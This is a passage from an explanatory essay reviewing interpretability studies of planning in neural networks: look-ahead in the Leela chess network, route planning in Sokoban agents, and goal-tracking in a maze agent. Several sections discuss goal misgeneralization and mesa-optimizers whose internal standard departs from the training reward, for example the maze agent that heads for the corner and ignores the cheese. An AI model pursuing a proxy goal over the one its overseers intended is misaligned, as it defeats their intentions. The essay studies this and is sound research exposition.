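Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if the network moves it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. Each head computes 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that set how much information moves from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest number in L12H12 was the one for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

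They then set that one number to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. The result is very specific, since the network computes about 1.5 million such numbers in a forward pass. But the link was not decisive in most puzzles. In the minority where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 numbers did more damage than removing the link.

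Another group of heads seems to help work out the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move itself. They tested only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, where there should be consequences left to work out. In 60% of these, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

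Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the first move's. It scores pairs of squares as L12H12 does. Applied after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. This accuracy was possible because the filter kept only puzzles with a nearly forced continuation that the network finds.

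Nobody has firmly connected the probe's result to the patching result. Erik Jenner, the lead author, told Filan in *38.3*, a 2024 podcast interview, that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often ruins the network's play, but so do other changes of similar size. His team had no result in which adding a direction made the network switch to a move that fitted a different future. He also said that on some puzzles none of the interventions had any effect, even after filtering.

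### Longer lines and rival lines

Diogo Cruz repeated these experiments on longer puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The results varied so much with the type of puzzle that he sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In one type of five-move puzzle, the solver twice sacrifices a piece that the opponent takes, and the fifth move lands on a new square. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in these puzzles, but almost no effect in another type, where the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

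Cruz found the same ordering for the third move, and a less consistent version of it for the seventh. He infers that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. Some types of puzzle do not fit his scheme, and the importance of individual heads also varies by type. Patching L12H12 had the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles, lowering the log-odds by 0.73 on average, but only in puzzles where the opponent captures the first piece and the third move lands elsewhere. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, a head in the same layer, matters more in those that do not.

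The network seems to look ahead no further than about the seventh move. In Cruz's 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. The evidence for look-ahead to the fifth move is fairly good in some kinds of position, but it is thin for the seventh.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network looks ahead along more than one line of play. He needed positions where the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where each first move leads to a clear reply and a clear follow-up. The two first moves and two follow-ups also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. In these, patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The effects were smaller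 than in puzzles with a single line, and each group of puzzles Cruz charted had between 36 and 111 positions.

So the network can represent two futures in one forward pass, and both can affect its choice. Part of the result is arithmetic, however, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1. Anything that lowers the probability of one line raises the others, whether or not the network weighs them against each other. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines independently, with little information crossing between them. The network seems to assess two candidate moves side by side, and the output stage then selects the one with the higher score, which would be a simple kind of comparison.

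Jenner described a better-designed test to Filan, though his team tried it on only a few puzzles and never published it. Each puzzle had two different first moves that led to checkmate. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves, but collapsed when they interfered with both. A network should behave this way if it registers that either mate is enough to win. The evidence remains anecdotal because the team did not find an easy way to collect many such positions.

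### Has the network just learned longer patterns?

In the discussion of Jenner's online account, a critic proposed that the network might instead use what the critic calls multi-move pattern recognition. It could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h column. Further training would add exceptions for when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so on this view any network that solves these puzzles would produce the patching results, however it solves them.

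The difference between a stored heuristic and lookahead should show in unfamiliar positions. If a piece could block this mate, but no training game had included such a block, the pattern recogniser would still recommend the sacrifice, while a network that looked ahead would find the block.

Jenner replied that he sees a continuous range between pattern recognition and search. A network might learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, or a more general version that also works for the mirror image on the other side of the board, for any piece sacrificed on g6, or for rook mates on any column. At the far end of the range is a search algorithm that uses no chess knowledge. He would put Leela somewhere in the middle, because mechanisms such as L12H12 seem to serve a broad range of positions. The critic answered that a network could have general components for things like piece movement and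 still be doing pattern recognition, and that only combining them to handle an unseen sequence would count as looking ahead.

The critic then tested the network on chess problems, which composers design to be hard to guess and which look unlike ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, 1,895 passed filters for normal rules, a correct solution and a single winning first move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten turns. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

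The network solved deeper mates more often than shorter ones. If it had been calculating, the longer mates should have been harder, as they are for people and for engines that search. Its value output also showed no sign that it had found a win. It put White's winning chances at around 40% when it got the first move right, whatever the depth of the mate, and at around 30% when it got the move wrong. When White had much less material than Black, the estimate fell to about zero, although White was winning in every position. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of the network's skill, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

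Jenner answered that the problems are probably too hard. He suspected that the network often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without representing why it works. He had meant his own filter to exclude such cases, since a much weaker network would probably find a natural-looking move too. He also agreed with much of the criticism. He thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

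The result on depth is weak evidence against look-ahead, because only the first move counted and, as the critic suggested, short problems may have more surprising first moves. The win estimates are stronger evidence. A network that had followed a line to checkmate ought to estimate its chance of winning at close to 100%, not 40%. But Jenner and colleagues studied different positions. Their findings and these results can both hold if the network looks ahead in some forcing positions of a familiar kind and relies on patterns elsewhere.

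One of Cruz's side experiments also supports the critic. He wanted positions in which two different first moves each force mate on the solver's next turn. Lichess's four million puzzles seemed to contain none, so he built some by hand. The network sometimes chose neither mate, although the positions were fairly simple and a general search two turns deep would have found both. In one position that the network got wrong, L12H12 still linked the right squares, but only weakly.

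### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

The debate so far rests on the assumption that if look-ahead works, the network will play the move that look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised November 2026) tests that assumption on the same network. It uses the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing what remains through the policy output.

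The moves read off in this way get steadily better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the version that stopped before the first layer was rated 351, the middle layers about 1,000, and the complete network 2,268. Within a single puzzle, improvement can be much less smooth. Sandmann and colleagues describe a puzzle with much the same idea as the sacrifice on g6. Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, White takes it with a pawn, and a black rook checkmates on h6. The table gives the probability of three possible first moves at several depths, with the layers numbered from 0 to 14.

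| Depth | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 6.5% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| Layer 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Final output | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The queen move gives check but loses the queen for nothing. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it reflects a learned rule that queen checks tend to matter. At layer 12 the top choice is the rook move that gives checkmate in the solution, played one turn too early. Information about the third move could be affecting the score for the first, but Sandmann and colleagues interpret the choice as an ordinary attacking idea.

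In this puzzle, the network ends up choosing the correct move. In many others, it ranks the correct move first at some middle layer but ends up choosing a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filtering similar to that of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the network to find the solver's remaining moves after being given the first one, so the winning idea was within its ability.

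In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the solver gives up material, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3%, the network's final choice is a quiet move instead. About 46% of the solutions end in checkmate, and in roughly half of these the mate comes on the solver's second turn, so even one step of reliable look-ahead would have been enough to find it.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log-odds. Removing the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases, and in one example it cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network was therefore still looking ahead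 in these positions, and its look-ahead favoured the correct move, but it played a different one.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first just before its last block of neurons, so it usually drops the move at the end. To see what this change favours, Sandmann and colleagues scored moves with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Moves favoured in early and middle layers tend to create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This caution is sensible in most games but wrong in a puzzle whose solution starts with a sacrifice.

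They tested this account by steering the network's activations. For each term, they used positions from ordinary games to compute a direction in the activations that would increase the network's preference for it, and then pushed against the cautious preferences. The best version made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting led the network to solve 519 that it had failed and fail 129 that it had solved. Random directions did much worse.

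This is good evidence that learned caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering lets the look-ahead result reach the output. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had got right, where the logit lens found no earlier solution to recover. Puzzle solutions are bold, so steering may help simply by making the network bolder.

Training on these positions would not have taught the network this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training-time tree search on the forgotten puzzles, and the resulting training targets put an average of 93.1% of their weight on the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so a preference that suited ordinary games carried over to them. Several other Leela networks show the same forgetting, though the researchers tested its causes in only one.

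This makes look-ahead a less reliable guide to how a network will behave. An inspector who found the network using L12H12 and the third move's square would expect it to play the sacrifice, and would be wrong in 8,648 puzzles. An inspector who watched only the moves would make the opposite mistake, concluding that the network could not find these combinations although its middle layers had already picked the right first move.

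### Representation and use, but not yet search

The evidence is strong for *representation* and, at least in forcing positions with sacrifices, for *use*, two of the five claims set out earlier. Together they amount to look-ahead, although the line between look-ahead and elaborate pattern matching remains blurry. Cruz, whose experiments go furthest, says he cannot tell whether he found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

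*Comparison* has only partial support. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but he notes that it could instead look ahead without searching, by following a single promising line and falling back on some safe move by habit if that line turns out badly. In Cruz's positions with rival lines, both lines affected the choice, which is some evidence against this as a complete explanation.

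There is little evidence of *scoring*. The value output estimates winning chances, but the forgotten puzzles suggest that the network does not apply this estimate to the positions its candidate moves lead to. Sandmann and colleagues ran the value output on the positions after the correct move and after the move the network preferred. It rated the correct one higher in 97.0% of cases, so if the policy output chose moves by that standard, it would have solved nearly all of these puzzles. The policy may instead use a cruder score, or a collection of chess rules with no single objective. Jenner thinks the network could even carry out a kind of search without representing the goal of winning. He doubts that his team's experiments would have revealed it if the network were optimizing for something else that usually goes along with winning.

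Nobody has tested *replacement* in Leela, for example by trying to change its aim from checkmate to winning the queen. Jenner's team did not look for a component that holds such an aim, and he thinks one is quite unlikely to exist.

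## Do agents trained only on reward learn to plan?

Leela learned to predict the moves that a tree search favoured, so its look-ahead might imitate that hand-written search. Agents trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned from reward alone, with no planner to imitate, yet they provide better evidence of internal search than Leela does.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box in a corridor may cut the player off from everything beyond it. A push that makes the level unsolvable can look harmless for dozens of moves. An agent that always goes for the nearest target will fail many levels that it could have solved by working out the later pushes first.

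Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on computer-generated levels with four boxes each. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training was "model-free", meaning that the agent had no simulator of the game to plan with, was not trained to predict the next board, and had no planning procedure written into it.

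The agent's network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every square, and each application uses only that square and its neighbours. It is also recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. This memory holds a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, the network runs a sequence of three layers three times before each move. Each run through the sequence is called a tick.

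Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of new levels of the easiest kind, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in component for simulating possible futures. The agent also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four.

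Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by making the trained agent stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, so the agent got more computation but no new information. Its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. The extra steps could let an agent search further, but they wouldn't help one that only looked up stored responses. However, a network could also improve by applying the same heuristics repeatedly until its answer settles, so the result is consistent with internal search but doesn't prove it.

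### Reading the plan from the agent's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this design. They guessed that if it planned, it would store its plan square by square, in the part of its memory that belongs to each square. They tested for two facts about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
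- the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it

Each can take the value up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let each level play out before labelling its squares.

They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 memory values that one layer holds for a square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' memory values barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

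The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how the routes develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan predicted the agent's later behaviour better with each successive tick, on the whole. In levels they built to show how routes grow, some routes grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, with several growing at once.

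The plans also changed when a route would not work. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, but the agent could not get behind the box to push it that way. A few ticks later, the decoded plan showed a longer route. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan sent one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan went around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only in some levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished.

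These are selected examples, and they do not show why the plan changed. A more systematic experiment used levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the agent builds its route backward from the far end and the route must reach the entrance before it can affect the first push.

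### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. By default, the agent took the short option. They then edited its memory with the directions that their probes had learned, marking the squares of the short route "never" and the start of the long one with a single arrow. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

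| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it. The trained directions still did much better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also made 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed without extra thinking time. When they used the trained directions to write the missing part of the plan into its memory, the agent solved many of these levels.

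Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own agent of the same design and ran a harder test, using positions from difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the direction the probe read at a box's square changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. The same interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases, respectively.

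This seems to contradict the table, where interventions on the agent's path worked best, but the two experiments differed. Bush and colleagues also erased the short path, and when they skipped that step, success fell much more for interventions on the agent's path than for those on the box's route. The boxes' routes probably matter most to the plan, and the agent's movements mostly follow from them.

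In the 2024 study, the agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which started within the first five steps. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved faster during the cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained the agent and let it stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, it often stood still instead. Training had therefore taught the agent to delay while its plan was poor, although some of the cycles may have been accidents.

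### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps and saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million. The two facts about each square became readable early in this period. Copies in which these facts were more readable also gained more from extra thinking time. Readability and the gain from extra time could both have increased just because the agent was getting better at the game, but the interventions on the finished agent make a causal link more plausible.

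Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps, and most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million (3.5%). After about 200 million steps, the benefit stopped growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned better heuristics for when to think. If so, a behavioural test late in training would understate how much the agent plans. Anyone watching for the first signs of planning would have to look very early in training.

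### Has anyone checked these results independently?

The Bush and Taufeeque groups trained separate agents and found similar plans, so the plans are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The groups were not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both papers. Both also found evidence of planning in a network without a recurrent memory, which they studied in less detail.

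A more unusual check came in October 2026 from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a study of whether AI agents can do research without a clear measure of progress. Its system, Station, lets several language-model agents run experiments and read each other's results. Du and Chung gave Station Bush and colleagues' question, the game and a trained Sokoban agent, but withheld the original findings and turned off web access.

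Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts, and Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. It did best at finding information about the future in the agent's memory. It did less well at explaining how plans develop and at changing them, and it did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

This supports the claim that the agent represents its future moves, but it is a weak replication. Station studied the same kind of agent in the same game, and Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. A language model also scored the reports, though a blinded expert largely agreed with its scores. The language models might have seen the original paper in training, which turning off the web would not prevent. They did not reproduce its finding that plans grow from both ends, which is some evidence that they were not simply repeating it.

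### The algorithm in the weights

Better evidence for growth from both ends comes from the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the agent from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plans without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. Taking the same number from every square gives a map of the whole board, called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels between them. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. (Some channels store the map a square or two out of place, or with the sign reversed.)

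The researchers identified 59 channels that carry the plan, which they call path channels. They then stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Disrupting the path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while disrupting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Disrupting a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels disrupted doesn't fully explain the difference.

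The weights connecting these channels carry out a procedure that the researchers could follow:

1. *Start.* Weights that read the board activate path channels beside the boxes and targets. These are the first pieces of possible routes.
2. *Extend.* Other weights lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
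3. *Stop.* Walls and other boundaries contribute negative values, which keep routes from running through them.
4. *Prune.* The weights that extend routes also spread negative values back along a route that has hit an obstacle. The route weakens, and an alternative can take over.
5. *Choose.* Where routes call for pushes in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.

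The last step applies only to channels for the near future, roughly the next ten moves. Separate channels hold later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. Once the network has box routes, it copies them into channels for the agent's movement, works out how the agent can reach the boxes, and extracts the next move.

### One small level, step by step

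The invented level below shows how these steps fit together. The room is walled on all sides, and the agent starts in the top left corner.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | agent | | | |
| Row 2 | | box | | |
| Row 3 | | | wall | |
| Row 4 | | | | target |

The wall in the middle leaves two shortest routes for the box, each four pushes long. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

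At the start, both the box-down and box-right channels become active on the box's square. Near the target, box-right becomes active at row 4, column 3, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target. Box-down becomes active at row 3, column 4, because pushing a box down from there would also put it on the target.

The two routes then grow from both ends. From the box, one extends down to row 3, column 2, and the other right to row 2, column 3. From the target, the first extends back to row 4, column 2, and the second to row 2, column 4. The weaker turning weights connect the pieces at the corners. The network now represents two complete routes, which begin with different pushes.

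Suppose box-down has a strength of 0.50 on the box's square and box-right has 0.46. To simplify the suppression, let each direction's new strength be 1.5 times its old one, minus half of the other's. After one round the strengths are 0.52 and 0.44, and after four rounds they are 0.80 and 0.16. The gap doubles each round, so box-right falls below zero in the fifth round and drops out, even though it started only 0.04 behind.

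Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in the real network, in a level with two equally good routes. During the agent's second step, the network settled on the route that goes down first, because its weights slightly favour that direction. When they removed the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active.

A wall added at row 4, column 3 blocks the route that goes down first. That route still grows from the box, turns right in the bottom row and runs into the wall. The wall square gets a negative value in the box-right channel, which spreads back through row 4, column 2, and up that column to the box. Box-down weakens there until box-right is stronger, and the box takes the other route.

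In the 2025 paper, the researchers traced this kind of backtracking in a much larger level. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the plan ran straight through it. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a route had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. Changing the sign kept the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, including the competition between directions.

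The researchers found the same features in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights, though the suppression pattern was clear in only most of them. They also tracked this pattern through training in the main network. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through, the weights had the right signs, with each direction reinforcing itself and suppressing the others. Their measure reaches its maximum as soon as the signs are right, however small the weights are, and the weights kept growing long afterwards. That point therefore marks when the pattern began, which may be well before it much affected the agent's choices.

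The network's design probably makes this algorithm easier to learn. Its memory has the same layout as the board and its weights connect neighbouring squares, which suits extending a route one square at a time. Routes in Sokoban also have obvious starting points at both ends. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general-purpose environment.

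### Does the planner have an objective?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent did not search. They had failed to find a probe that could read the value of each plan. They had also found that thinking time did not help the agent more on levels where A\*, the route-finding method, had to examine more positions.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of the same network and claimed that it was a mesa-optimizer with an internal planning process and a learned value function. Their earlier search for a value attached to each whole plan may have failed because the network compares the strengths of competing directions at each square. Finding these comparisons took a detailed study of the weights, even though the network has only about 1.3 million parameters, which illustrates how little a few failed probes can rule out.

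The claim about the value function is less secure. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a route works like an estimate of its value, because targets strengthen routes, obstacles weaken them, and the network chooses the strongest. They also tested what this strength measures. The agent loses reward with every step, so a shorter route is better. They edited the agent's memory at the start of a level to contain two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

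The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, with some bias from its weights. In normal play, routes grow at a limited speed, so the first to connect is usually the shortest, and this rule leads to nearly the same choices as the training reward. With the edited memory, the rule and the reward favour different routes. This is a small, harmless example of the gap between the score used in training and the standard a network applies internally, which Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

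It is harder to say whether that standard counts as an explicitly represented objective. Nobody has found a component that stores something like "get every box onto a target" and applies it to finished plans. The preference for targets is spread over many weights, along with a preference for straight lines and a slight preference for going down first. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan. I would call what the network does internal search with a crude score.

 

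On the five-claim scale, these agents have good evidence for representation, use and comparison, partial evidence for scoring, and weaker evidence for replacement. Moving a target on the board moves the plan, but that only changes the network's input. Weakening one route or writing in another changes how the agent gets boxes to targets, but not its aim. None of these experiments made the planner work towards something else, such as gathering the boxes in a corner.

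## What did the maze-solving agents reveal about internal goals?

The Sokoban agents compare routes, but nobody has found a place where any of them stores the aim of getting boxes onto targets. In one maze-solving network, researchers did find where the target is tracked, and they could often move that target by editing a single number. They still don't know how the network finds its way there.

### The cheese in the corner

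In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. The mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the agent still navigated the mazes competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

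They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Training gave this agent no reason to prefer the cheese, because going to the corner had always earned the same reward. In another of their experiments, similar to the earlier example of the red doors, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design and the training algorithm.

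More varied training helps reduce misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a game in which the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level, misgeneralization fell sharply when the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of training levels. The maze agent needed more variation. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region of the upper right corner and gradually widened that region, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

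CoinRun also showed that one agent can learn two wrong goals. The agent was trained with a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop in front of the wall.

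These results all concern the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Their formal test for goal pursuit also uses only the paths an agent takes. An agent passes if pursuit of some reward explains its path better than a fixed set of responses does.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

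Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, which differed in how far from the top right corner the cheese could appear during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the one trained with cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers. It takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move, with no memory between moves.

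When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and in a few mazes to neither. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese the closer the cheese was to the corner, and the closer it was to the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line.

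The straight-line distance is the odd factor, because walls make it irrelevant to an agent that is only trying to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues therefore infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 of the networks, and the effect of this distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

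To look for the goal inside the network, researchers examined the activations about halfway through, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. When they moved the cheese around, the high values in 11 of the channels followed it.

To test whether the agent uses these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

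The 11% means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. A control experiment also suggests this. Swapping the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So only the first group's effect depends on the cheese's position, and most of that effect remains when the position stays the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suspect that they had picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

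### Moving the target

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should send the agent to that position. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on a single maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position. In other cases it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

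To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted every open square in turn, and scored the direct path from the start to that square. If the network gives the correct moves along the path probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is a kind of average probability per step, so that long paths and short ones are comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

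These scores are useful for comparing one edit with another, but they are a poor guide to how often the agent reaches its destination. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. It would arrive more often than that, because it can hesitate or take a wrong turn and come back.

The edits worked much better when the target square was near the route from the start, in the bottom left, to the top right corner, and got worse with distance from that route. They also got worse in larger mazes. Even far from the route, though, an edited network was more likely than an unedited one to head for the chosen square. The network's original tendency to go to the corner seems to compete with the edit without cancelling it.

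Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

### Is a false position a new goal?

Mini and colleagues also tried a second kind of intervention. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get what they call the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every later step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

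This makes more sense if the vector means "there is cheese at this spot" than if it measures how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese. Adding a measure of attraction should strengthen the pull, but an agent that already registers the cheese gains nothing from registering it again. The other results mostly fit this reading. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only when the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position.

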